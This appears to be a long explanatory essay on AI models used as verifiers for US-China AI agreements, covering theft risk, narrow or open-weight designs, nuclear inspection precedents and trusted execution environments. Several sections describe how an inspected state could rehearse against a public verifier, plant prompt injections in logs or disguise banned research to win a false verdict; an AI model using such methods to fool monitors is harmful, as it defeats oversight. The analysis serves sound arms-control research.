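# Whether an AI verifier shared by rival states would be worth stealing, and how capable it should be

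## What an AI verifier is and why someone might steal it

An AI verifier is a proposed AI model that would examine a party's AI activity and report whether that activity complies with an agreement. The idea comes from research on how rival governments could verify limits on AI development, a field that borrows much of its thinking from nuclear arms control.

In a reference case from War on the Rocks, a security-policy outlet, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a set amount of computing, and to carry out runs of that size only under monitoring. Each side's data centres log what their chips do. Some months in, one government might doubt a large block of the other's logged work, which is recorded as an existing model answering users' questions but could be training in disguise. The operator would then feed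 the logs, and the code behind them, to a model inside a sealed computer that both governments have vetted. The model would work through the material and perhaps rerun part of the computation to check the recorded result. The only output to leave the machine would be a yes or no on whether the work complies.

*If you can't trust then verify* proposes two machines of this kind. One computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every output file and can do nothing more. The other, an "Auditor computer", takes a small sample of the traffic, reruns the calculation on the inputs and checks the result against the recorded hash. It may then analyse the sample in any way, for instance by looking for bomb-making instructions. It sends out only a signed message that the sample was within the treaty and that the inputs reproduced the recorded hash. The operator can accept such unrestricted analysis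 because it covers only a small fraction of the traffic and takes place in a secure environment.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, lists 28 ways of checking a ban on certain kinds of AI research. In one of them, an AI would have a wider job, screening all the production and research code of high-risk organisations, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. The AI would report only what bears on compliance. Scher's sample finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research", which gives the human inspectors more than a yes or no but none of the code.

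The *inspected party*, known in the technical literature as the prover, is the state or company whose data centres, models or records the verifier examines. A model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without its maker's permission. *Custody* means who physically and legally holds the verifier's weights, and under what controls. Custody is awkward between rivals because a state that held the verifier alone could tamper with it or study it at leisure, and the other state would have little reason to believe the verifier's answers.

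### Why inspection needs secrecy on both sides

The inspected party's secrets are its model weights, training data and code, any of which may have commercial or military value. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defines confidentiality as protecting such material from unauthorised access, "especially theft". If a rival learned the design of a frontier model through an inspection, the inspected state would lose more than it gained from the agreement.

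Arms control has mostly relied on human inspectors, who remember what they see. Harack (2026) bases much of his case in *AI Verification* on the difference between human inspectors and software. Programmers can write code that keeps and transmits nothing beyond what the job requires, and every party can examine that code "down to the byte" beforehand. No one can give the same guarantee about a person. When the inspector is an AI model, people can read the program that surrounds it and controls what goes in and out, but they can't learn what the model will do by reading its billions of weights. The guarantee Harack describes therefore tells the parties much more about what the verifier can leak than about whether it judges honestly.

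The verifying side also has secrets, which Harack calls the less obvious half of the problem. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them. An inspected party that knows the tests in detail can also prepare for them and pass while breaking the rule in spirit. For an AI verifier, this danger is *rehearsal*, which means using a copy of the verifier in private to learn what it would pass. A copy would reveal more than a leaked test, because a cheat could try one disguise after another on it until one passed.

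Some of the technology for two-sided secrecy already exists. Harack cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic examined code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. It relied on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can prove which code it runs. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. He suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

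### Three ways to run a technical test

An AI model is only one option for running the technical tests that check an inspected party's claims. Baker and colleagues compare three options.

*Hard-coded tests* are ordinary software, with every step of the analysis fixed in advance. They are predictable, and nobody would gain much general ability by stealing one. But the programmers must foresee what an evasive state might do and write tests general enough to cover it. Rules on how the inspected party formats its records would make this somewhat easier. Baker and colleagues wrote their detailed protocols for hard-coded tests in case neither human nor AI auditors are available, though either could run the same protocols.

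*Human auditors* can improvise, designing a new test when a first result looks odd. But to do so they must see intermediate results, and each one reveals something about the inspected party's secrets. The parties can agree to limit how much the auditors see. In the extreme case, volunteers would work in physical isolation.

*AI auditors* would improvise as people do, and their operators can wipe their memory afterwards. A model's weights need not change while it is in use. Whatever it reads during an inspection sits in temporary storage, which the operator can erase, and the next inspection starts from the same weights. However, Baker and colleagues said in July 2025 that it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough, and they expected logistical and cybersecurity problems in deploying them.

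Their doubt about capability is now more outdated than their doubt about reliability. In June 2026 Scher pointed to the growing use of commercial AI tools that review code for bugs and security holes, and he thought some could be adapted to look for treaty violations. His remaining worries are about using such a tool on an opponent's code. Outsiders would have to confirm that the right review happens every time it should. The AI would have to resist manipulation by the people whose code it reads, avoid sabotaging the process, and be good at the relevant skills. A company looking for its own bugs only has to worry seriously about the AI's skills.

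Choosing how much the auditor may report is separate from choosing the auditor. Baker and colleagues describe a range, from a single yes or no about compliance up to unlimited intermediate findings. A yes-or-no answer protects secrets very well because it carries at most one bit of information. A thousand inspections would reveal at most a thousand bits, roughly two lines of text, provided that nothing else leaks from the machine. But a government that receives only a "no" has no evidence to show the accused. A middle setting would let the auditor name which part of a declaration deserves a closer look.

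### Why a better verifier may be a more tempting target

The case for worrying about theft has five steps, which come from separate works. Joining them is an inference that no single author makes.

1. Checking frontier AI takes a highly capable model.
2. A model that capable is capable at many other things as well.
3. General capability is worth stealing.
4. A verifier that rivals share comes within reach of people its makers do not trust.
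5. So the better the verifier, the more tempting the target.

Work by people who would like AI verifiers to succeed supports the first premise. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes that a model can stand in for a trusted third party, a neutral go-between to whom two people would both show their secrets. The model must keep no memory between uses, strict controls must govern what flows in and out, and testing or theory must have shown that it is capable enough for the task. Some treaty tasks require a highly capable model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that properly evaluating a rival's model may require repeated experiments and further training of that model, with direct access to its weights. They suggest that the two sides jointly build an "evaluations bot" to do this, since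 neither would trust the other's staff. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, from March 2026, adds that AI capabilities still outpace evaluators' ability to test them.

How much the first premise requires depends on what the two states have agreed to. Checking a cap on training computation is mostly accounting, as long as the logs haven't been falsified. Checking a ban on certain research is harder. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. Counting chips won't detect work on that scale, so at a declared company someone has to read the code and understand it.

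Baker and colleagues indirectly support the second premise. They think AI auditors may become feasible because AI systems are rapidly improving at long software engineering and research tasks. Those are the skills that AI companies most want for building new models. The evaluations bot would run experiments and train models, much as an AI researcher does, so the first good auditors will probably be general models put to a special use. But the skills may be separable, and a developer who set out to build a specialist might succeed.

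There is some evidence for the third premise in what companies already fear. Anthropic, in a post on AI leadership in 2028, describes a favourable future in which American policymakers have disrupted "China's distillation attacks". *Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs, which transfers ability without anyone taking the weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but people don't bother to copy things that have no value. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would confer a lasting and decisive advantage, and a government that believed this would highly value a model that closed the gap. Behavioural training would not protect the verifier after a theft, since MIRI reports that no defence yet stops a determined attacker who holds a model's weights from getting round the behaviour its developer specified. The thief's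 incentive, though, depends on the *prize value*, meaning the gain from the stolen verifier beyond what the thief already has, and a state with models of its own may gain little.

The fourth premise follows from the sharing. A state will not accept verdicts from a model that its rival trained in secret, since the rival could have trained it to overlook some things and invent others. The state will want to know how the model was trained, and probably to examine the weights. The model must also run on hardware close to data that the inspected party does not want to move. Baker and colleagues plan for a case that commercial security rarely considers, in which a government coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. A treaty would also give the rival's engineers access to the site where the shared verifier runs, whereas a frontier company keeps its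 ordinary model in its own facilities, among its own staff.

The fifth step holds only if the other four are true and each gain in judgement brings a gain in general ability, which in turn makes the verifier more worth stealing. The step concerns only how tempting the verifier is to steal, not whether a thief could succeed. The argument also leaves out rehearsal, which gives a state that intends to cheat a reason to steal even a verifier with no general ability.

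Three answers are available, and they part company at different premises.

People who want to keep the verifier narrow or weak reject either the first premise or the second. One way to reject the first is to have the inspected party do the hard work of producing a *certificate*, which is evidence, such as a formal proof, that lets a simple program check a claim. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong points out that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model behaves as claimed. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Rejecting the second premise means building a capable specialist, perhaps using *capability removal*, which refers to training methods meant to leave a model without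 a given skill or body of knowledge, rather than filters placed around the model.

A second group would use an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download. They can accept that checking takes capability and that capability is general, but they deny the third premise for this model because a thief gains nothing by stealing what is free. They must hold that public models are good enough for the work, and they must accept that inspected parties can rehearse against the verifier, since each already has a copy.

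The remaining answer is to build a strong verifier and guard it. Supporters of this approach accept the first three premises and the conclusion, but dispute how much exposure the fourth premise entails. They argue that an inspected party can submit to a model's judgement without being able to copy the model, if the protection is good enough. RAND's scale for the protection of weights runs from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and a verifier shared by great powers would face attackers at the upper end. Scher and Thiergart warn that, theft aside, a model capable enough for some verification task may not be trustworthy enough to be given it.

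### Where US-China work on verification stands

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI regularly. Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) for the Associated Press that in September, after a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. At the dialogue in Shenzhen, the two sides were to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that on 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that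 use AI. An alert line and shared testing methods help prepare for verification, but neither lets one state check the other's data centres. A promise to involve humans in military decisions is also hard to confirm from outside.

Proposals for verification come mainly from researchers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has since recommended that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

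*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, is the most direct treatment of verification between the two countries. Shih, Song and colleagues sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and regard the three as complementary. They judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and say that arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. The best available estimate for AI verifiers in particular is from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024. They put AI review that handles sensitive data and releases only a harmless result one to four years away, which means between late 2025 and late 2028.

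## The case for a narrow or weakened verifier

Most of the danger in sharing a verifier comes from abilities that its checks may not need. A thief could do little with a model that can only tell training logs from logs of answering users' questions. An insider at the shared site couldn't use it to write attack code or pick out the most valuable parts of a rival's research. Engineers from two hostile governments would also find it easier to vet a small program than a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Arms control has precedents for deliberately choosing a less capable instrument.

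### Narrow, weak and limited in output

People who ask for a "simple" verifier may mean any of three things. A *narrow* verifier has few skills but may be excellent at them, like a chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else. A *weak* verifier has low general ability. Like a small chatbot, it may attempt almost any task, but it does none as well as the models a rival already runs. A verifier *limited in output* may be as broad and capable as its makers like, but the machine around it releases only an agreed message, such as yes or no. The "Auditor computer" from the opening section is limited only in output, since it may analyse its sample in any way.

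An output limit protects the inspected party's secrets, but it doesn't make the weights less valuable to a thief. The limit is enforced by software and hardware outside the model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without it. A model that had only answered yes or no about other people's code would then write code on request.

Limiting the verifier to one bit per inspection does hinder two slower ways of exploiting it. Distillation needs many informative outputs, so a copier would have almost nothing to train on. Rehearsing in real inspections is equally slow, and every failed disguise risks exposing the cheat. Even a yes-or-no verifier can leak a little, though. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that a device can pass on one bit by failing on purpose. He proposes that the two sides agree beforehand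 on how many faults they will tolerate.

A narrow or weak verifier is less worth stealing, because a thief gains only the narrow skill or a model no better than its own. Even so, if both governments are allowed to inspect the verifier closely enough to trust it, they may also know it well enough to practise against it. A narrow verifier therefore has to rely on checks that still work when the inspected party knows them.

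### The cameras of the Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies lets member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Its text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), permits four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each, which is the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still show up as separate. Still and video cameras may resolve no better than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. Every sensor must also be "commercially available to all States Parties".

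The negotiators also guarded against an overflown state meeting its obligation with a poor camera. When that state supplies the aircraft, it has to fit sensors of the maximum permitted capability unless both sides agree otherwise. A commission of the member states can consider better sensors later.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, commercial satellite images resolve 25 centimetres, which is finer than the treaty's caps allow. No member would have gained much by stealing another's treaty camera, and every state knew before a flight how much detail the visitors could record. The rule on commercial availability supports the case for a public model as much as the case for a weak one.

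The precedent applies only partly to AI. Both sides can measure resolution with a test target because it is a physical quantity. To cap a verifier in the same way, two governments would have to agree on a measure of general ability and trust that nobody had built a model to score below its true ability.

### Warhead inspection and the search for a trustworthy machine

Inspecting a warhead raises the same conflict over secrets as inspecting a data centre. A state that dismantles warheads under a treaty must show that they are real, but the radiation that proves this also reveals their design. Since the early 1990s, laboratories have worked on *information barriers* to get round this problem. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes them as systems that process the sensitive measurement internally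 and display only a pass or a fail. The host has to be confident that the device leaks nothing, while the inspector has to be confident that the result comes from a true measurement and that the host has planted no hidden switch.

Every information barrier limits its output, but Kütt and Glaser found that almost thirty years of research had produced no system that satisfied both sides at once. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. One American design used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine it, and its successor collected data on a machine running a version of Windows XP. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) describes the inspector's worry that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light at will.

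Kütt and Glaser responded by using a machine simple enough for both sides to understand completely. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that "scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit". The chip's age is also a safeguard, because its makers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device nobody had yet imagined.

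The device compares the inspected item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. A detector counts gamma rays from the reference item and sorts them by energy into 256 channels, which the software merges into 12 broad bins. These 12 totals are the template. The device measures the inspected item in the same way and computes

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the inspected item, Tᵢ is the count in the same bin of the template, and the sum runs over all 12 bins. The larger the result, the less the two items resemble each other, and above a threshold that the parties have negotiated, the item fails. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and one measurement takes two to three minutes.

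Kütt and Glaser ran 150 measurements on a valid item, a cobalt source, and 150 on an invalid one, the same source with a little caesium added. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups, which showed that a very old chip can do the arithmetic and pick up a small difference in radiation. The test did not involve a real warhead or a host trying to build a convincing fake.

The part of this machine worth stealing is the template, since it records the radiation signature of a real weapon and the parties have to store it between inspections. Nobody would steal the machine for its computing power. But simplicity has not yet been enough to make such machines acceptable to rival states. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) were still working to make warhead confirmation acceptable for future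 treaties. Their neutron imaging system used a zero-knowledge protocol, a procedure that proves a claim true while revealing nothing else. It correctly passed a matching object and rejected one that did not match.

### The Chinese warhead-checking network

In April 2025, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, which proposes replacing the secret template with a neural network. The South China Morning Post drew wide attention to the proposal the following month.

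In their scheme, a neutron source causes fission in the warhead's uranium, which releases further neutrons. A polyethylene board with 400 holes stands between the warhead and an array of 1,024 detectors. The host plugs 60% of the holes in a pattern that the inspector doesn't know. The board scrambles the neutrons' paths, so the inspector can't work back from the readings to the shape of the weapon. The network takes the readings and returns 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

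The two sides would repeat the test with different patterns. Lyu and colleagues explain why with a standard puzzle about a cave, in which someone who doesn't know the password to a hidden door has an even chance of bluffing through each round. The chance of bluffing through 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536, but only if the rounds are independent. A trained network may misjudge the same fake in the same way every time, in which case repetition adds much less assurance than it does in the puzzle.

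The evidence so far comes from simulation. Lyu and colleagues generated readings for real warheads and for fakes with less-enriched uranium or with some of the uranium missing, then trained the network on the results. They report that it distinguishes the two well but give no error rate. The network also classed loose material as real when it had the same quantity and enrichment of uranium as a warhead. They count this as a success because it shows that the network doesn't depend on design details. But it also means that the network can confirm that enough weapons-grade uranium is present without being able to confirm that it is in a warhead. That could be enough for a treaty that limits uranium, but it might not be for one that counts warheads.

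To build trust, the inspector and the host would run the simulations and train the network together, then seal the finished program before use. *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*, The Star's reprint of a South China Morning Post report, lists three hurdles for the project. The team had cleared the first by training and testing the system on sensitive nuclear data. It still had to convince Chinese military leaders that nothing would leak, and persuade sceptical countries, especially the United States, to give up older methods.

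### What a stolen specialist could reveal

The Chinese network has no skill that a thief could use elsewhere, but its weights might still be worth stealing. Lyu and colleagues withheld details of some of the warhead designs they simulated because those details are secret. If the weights contain traces of those details, even a narrow model could be worth stealing for what it reveals about its training data.

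An attacker who has only a network's weights can sometimes recover examples from its training data by searching for a set of examples that would have produced those weights. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied this attack on simple two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. They proved that if the training examples don't span the full range of possible inputs, the search can have infinitely many solutions, some of them arbitrarily far from the real data. An attacker with no other information can't tell which solution is the true one. In their experiments on synthetic data and small photographs, the attack worked less well when the attacker knew less about the data in advance, and when the network had been trained more thoroughly.

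That is reassuring if the thief knows little about warheads, but a nuclear power would know roughly what a warhead's readings look like from its own weapons programme. The size of the training set also matters. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, more of the training data could be recovered, and in better quality, from models trained on fewer samples. A state has only a handful of warhead designs, although simulation can turn each of them into a great many samples. However, anything the thief recovered from the Chinese network would be scrambled detector readings, which are still some way from a blueprint, and nobody in this literature has tried to derive a design from such readings.

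Joint training makes secret data harder to use. If the inspector helps to assemble the training set, the inspector sees what goes into it, so the host will keep its real designs out. If the host assembles the set alone, the inspector can't rule out that the host trained the network to accept a particular fake as real.

Training the verifier only on non-secret data is safer. In *Object Detection of Components in a Radiograph for Treaty Verification*, Marshall, Komkov and Brubaker of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States trained a vision model on non-sensitive images to find an agreed component in an X-ray of a treaty item.

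Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, went further and changed what the network learns. Their network takes measurements of two objects and estimates how similar they are, so it depends less on memorising what any particular warhead looks like. They trained and tested it on 100 randomly generated arrangements of materials. It was then right 93.8% of the time on a published model of a Soviet warhead that was not used in training. A much smaller version ran on encrypted measurements, so its operator never saw the readings. It scored 93.4%, against 100% on the same data without encryption. An error rate of about one in fifteen is too high for a single inspection to settle an accusation, but Turturica and Iancu expect measurements from several angles to lower it.

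To guard against rehearsal, Turturica and Iancu would also give the network to an independent overseer and allow the host and the inspector only a limited number of test measurements, so that neither could find and exploit the network's weak points. Even a small network with no secrets in its training data may need an overseer for that reason.

The developers of a narrow AI verifier would face a similar choice of training data. If they trained it on real examples of banned research, its weights could contain some of that research, and companies would worry about their private code for the same reason. Public code and invented examples would be safer to train on, but the verifier might then miss techniques that exist only inside the leading laboratories.

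### Small trusted parts in AI verification

Some designs for verifying AI agreements already follow the nuclear researchers in keeping the trusted parts simple. Cankaya cites their three decades of failed attempts to build complex electronics that both sides could trust, and concludes that the AI field should mostly stop trying to do the same with advanced chips, because sabotage can be too hard to detect. In one case he mentions, researchers altered a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which added no circuitry and was almost invisible even under an electron microscope.

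Under his design, each side has to trust only devices it made itself, plus a few parts with no digital logic. Network taps in the inspected party's data centre compute hashes of the traffic and can't run any other program. The hashes travel to the verifying side along an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the inspected party an identical copy of the signal. The inspected party recomputes the hashes from its own records to confirm that the taps have sent nothing else. The splitter is little more than two strands of glass fused together, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope.

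Checking a recorded output still takes heavy computation, because the model has to be run again. Cankaya gives this work to a fast, untrusted machine controlled by a small trusted device. The small device passes on the inputs but withholds the output that the inspected party claims to have obtained, so the fast machine can match the record only by doing the calculation properly. The small device then compares the two results, which means it can be very simple and still check work it could never do itself.

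The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a similar preference, for manufacturing reasons. Once a leading-edge chip has been made, nobody can check its full structure, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. New verification features on AI chips would also take years to spread. Separate single-purpose devices in the network equipment don't need advanced manufacturing. The two sides could produce them together in older factories or test them afterwards, possibly after only several months of focused work. The Initiative pairs these devices with a data centre, verified by both sides, for the more complicated analysis. It admits that the difficulty and cost of fitting the devices at scale are unknown.

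Both designs keep evidence capture simple and leave interpretation to something more capable. They therefore offer good support for narrow instruments but much weaker support for a narrow judge. Cankaya says judging the purpose of a piece of AI work is "inherently complex", and wants the sealed environment to be programmable and powerful enough to run AI inspectors.

### Whether the precedents fit AI

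The main objection to a narrow verifier is that the conduct of a frontier model has no agreed template to check against. A warhead check relies on a few numbers, such as 12 gamma-ray totals, and physics determines what those numbers can be. A narrow AI verifier recognises only the violations its designers thought of, and a state with good researchers can look for others. Lawful and unlawful research may also differ only in the purpose of a few lines of code, which no instrument can measure.

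One reply is that many treaty questions are about quantities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) shows how much nuclear inspectors achieved by counting nuclear materials and delivery vehicles, mostly with simple measurements. An AI treaty could likewise require checks on how many chips a site holds or how much computing a training run used. A very simple program can do these checks if other devices authenticate the logs.

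The nuclear record also suggests that inspectors do not always need cleverer instruments. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, but an earlier system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons failed repeatedly because it concentrated on declared facilities and missed secret ones. Better analysis at the declared sites would not have found the secret ones. However, Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation, properties that software lacks.

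Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the computing used to train a model or the share of a data centre devoted to training, would reveal much about whether a state was complying with a list of approved models or a ban on certain uses. He may well be right about those rules, so whether a narrow verifier is enough depends largely on the wording of the treaty. Two governments that want a narrow verifier can write limits on computing and accept that small-scale research will escape them.

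They can also start with a weak verifier and replace it with a better one later. In Cankaya's system, the hashes bind the inspected party to its past records, which it must keep or be able to reproduce, and the verifying side can demand a sample at any later date. A cheat who evades this year's verifier therefore risks being caught when next year's checks the same records. However, the forbidden model may already exist by the time a better verifier reads them.

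## The case for using a model that is already public

Stealing an open-weight verifier would gain a thief almost nothing, however capable the model is, because its weights are already public. The verifier therefore wouldn't have to be narrow or weak to be a poor target. Guards would still have to protect the inspection machine, but only because of the records inside it.

A public model is also easier for the two states to agree on. Neither has to accept a model that its rival trained in secret, or hand over one of its own, and each can test it at home for as long as it likes.

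Those tests have limits, because a model's weights don't reveal how its maker trained it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A maker could have trained a model to overlook a certain kind of evidence, and a government searching the weights might never find out. This matters because the leading open-weight model in late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. The two governments could insist on a more transparent model, such as the one Mozilla says a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code, but they would probably have to accept a less capable verifier.

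### A model as the go-between

The proposal to use a model as a trusted third party dates from January 2025, when researchers at Google published *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They illustrate it with a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires could agree on a model, a prompt to pick the larger of two numbers, and rules that each input must be a whole number of limited size and each answer must be "first" or "second". They would then enter their figures into a sealed machine and read the answer.

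Cryptographers can already solve that puzzle without a model, and their method is better for two numbers. A model becomes useful when nobody can write the question as a formula, such as whether a body of code amounts to forbidden research. The privacy guarantee is weaker, though, because it depends on the model being good enough and the machine being properly sealed, rather than on mathematical problems that are known to be hard.

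The Google researchers also imagine an ideal version, in which engineers build an open model directly into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks signals, and cut the power between uses to wipe its memory. The chip can output only a number from 1 to 10.

Designs of this kind favour public models because a party can confirm that the right model is running only if it knows which weights to expect, and that is hard to arrange when the weights are secret. But *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* also warned that anyone can use their own computers to search for inputs that deceive an open model, and that an open model "may not be preferred" for this reason.

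### How a processor proves what it is running

Current designs use a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts its memory, instead of a purpose-built chip. A TEE proves to someone elsewhere which program it is running through a procedure called *remote attestation*. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the proof as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

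Hash(code) is a fingerprint of the loaded program, and the designers can add a fingerprint of the model's weights. The nonce is a random number that the person checking has just sent. The processor signs the fingerprint and the nonce with sk, a secret key held in its hardware. The person checking uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature came from a genuine processor, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program the two sides agreed on. Because the nonce is new each time, the machine's owner can't replay an old proof.

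Everyone involved has to trust the company that made the processor and its key. Duddu and He used hardware from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, so if the Chinese government relied on the same equipment, it would have to believe that neither would help the US government forge a signature.

A hostile owner may also attack the hardware directly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, mentions physically extracting keys as one method open to a state. Scher and Thiergart said it was unclear whether TEEs on existing AI chips could be made secure enough or whether new chips would be needed. Using a public model does not make the TEE more secure. If the TEE fails, the thief gets no valuable weights but may still get the inspected party's secrets or be able to forge a clean result.

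### The auditor in a box

The "auditor in a box" is a detailed design for putting an open-weight model inside a TEE to check private data. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes its central protocol, which works as follows.

1. The two parties write a *plan* that lists the inputs, every step of the analysis and the permitted outputs. Some steps are short programs, which appear in the plan word for word. Others are instructions to a named open-weight model. Both parties sign the plan, and any change to its scope needs new signatures from both.
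2. The TEE starts up and attests to the program it has loaded. Each party compares the fingerprint with the published code.
3. The parties encrypt their private data with a key that only the TEE can undo, and send the data in.
4. The machine checks whether each question falls within the plan. It refuses those that don't and never runs them.
5. A last filter releases only the agreed output. The filter can be ordinary code with no AI in it, so the parties can be sure that, say, a single bit comes out whatever the model does.

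In the developers' worked example, a chatbot user uploads a batch of her own messages, and the company that runs the chatbot may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work and what percentage are personal. The machine confirms that this is the permitted question, sorts the conversations and adds up the totals. It then applies a privacy rule that bars names, raw text and very small groups, and releases the counts. The user knows that the company has learned only this split.

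In a treaty, the messages would be a data centre's logs or a company's research code, and the question might be whether any of it shows a training run above the agreed limit. The protocol would be the same, but the parties would have much more reason to cheat.

The auditor in a box is a prototype that no opponent has seriously tried to break. It runs its examples from start to finish in a real TEE, but its demonstration lets anyone sign in as both parties and see both sides' data. Even a perfect version could check only the data it was given. To detect forbidden work that a company does elsewhere, the developers would send human auditors back regularly to look around and check that the machine is still connected to the company's real systems.

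### What Duddu and He measured

Duddu and He built the first full system of this type in September 2026, on a server with one Nvidia H100 chip. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The tasks were answering questions about a private document, finding what several private collections had in common, and answering questions from a private database.

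Their main concern was that a model inside a TEE can still reveal secrets in its answers. They trained each model to resist requests to repeat items marked as secret, and had a second model read every answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret indirectly. In the document task, hostile questions extracted secrets from two of the three unprotected models every time. With both protections in place, the average rate was 3% or lower for all three. The protections lowered the models' scores by less than two points out of 100 on the document questions, although one model fell from 78 to 64 on the comparison of collections.

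An answer that had taken two or three seconds took about 11 seconds with the check, and about 40 if it needed rewriting. Attestation added only about 0.1% to the running time in the document task. By comparison, *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier prototype for testing models inside TEEs, cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary use of a graphics chip. Duddu and He cite a purely cryptographic method that takes about five minutes per token (roughly a word) on a model of similar size.

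Speed is therefore no longer a serious objection for small models. The leak rates are less conclusive, because software identified which items were secret, and leaks of any it missed were not counted. Duddu and He also left out attacks that infer secrets from a processor's physical behaviour, which a state would certainly consider. A verifier that may only answer yes or no hardly needs their two protections, which would be more useful for an auditor that is allowed to explain its findings.

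Duddu and He measured accuracy on standard benchmark questions, where nobody had written the documents to mislead the reader. They didn't test whether an inspected party could get a false verdict out of the model.

The models Duddu and He ran were also tiny by current standards. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many as their largest model had. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 30 chips like theirs. Duddu and He expect scaling up to be straightforward because several chips can work together inside TEEs, but two hostile governments would have to vet every additional chip and connection.

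### Rehearsing against a public auditor

The main objection to a public verifier is that the inspected party already has a copy and can practice fooling it. Failed attempts would do it little harm, and nobody else would know about them. The signed plan makes the practice even more realistic because it gives the cheat the exact prompt and code as well as the model.

A cheating government has other advantages too. It has a state's money and specialists, and it controls the data that the auditor will read. If the auditor approves the data, the other side never sees them, so the disguise has to fool only the auditor, and the government has been able to study how the auditor responds to any data. Turturica and Iancu's solution for warhead inspection was to ration the test measurements each side could make, which is impossible when everyone can download the model.

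A cheat can rehearse two kinds of deception. One is *prompt injection*, in which the cheat plants text in the data that the model will mistake for an instruction. The other is disguise, such as writing up forbidden research to look like routine engineering. Disguise is harder to defend against because the material contains no planted instruction.

Rehearsing against a public model helps a cheat much less when the checks depend on arithmetic. Knowing how the verifier recomputes a recorded hash doesn't help a cheat produce a match. A public model is therefore harder to fool when it handles evidence of that kind than when it has to judge what a piece of work was for.

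### How far the replies go

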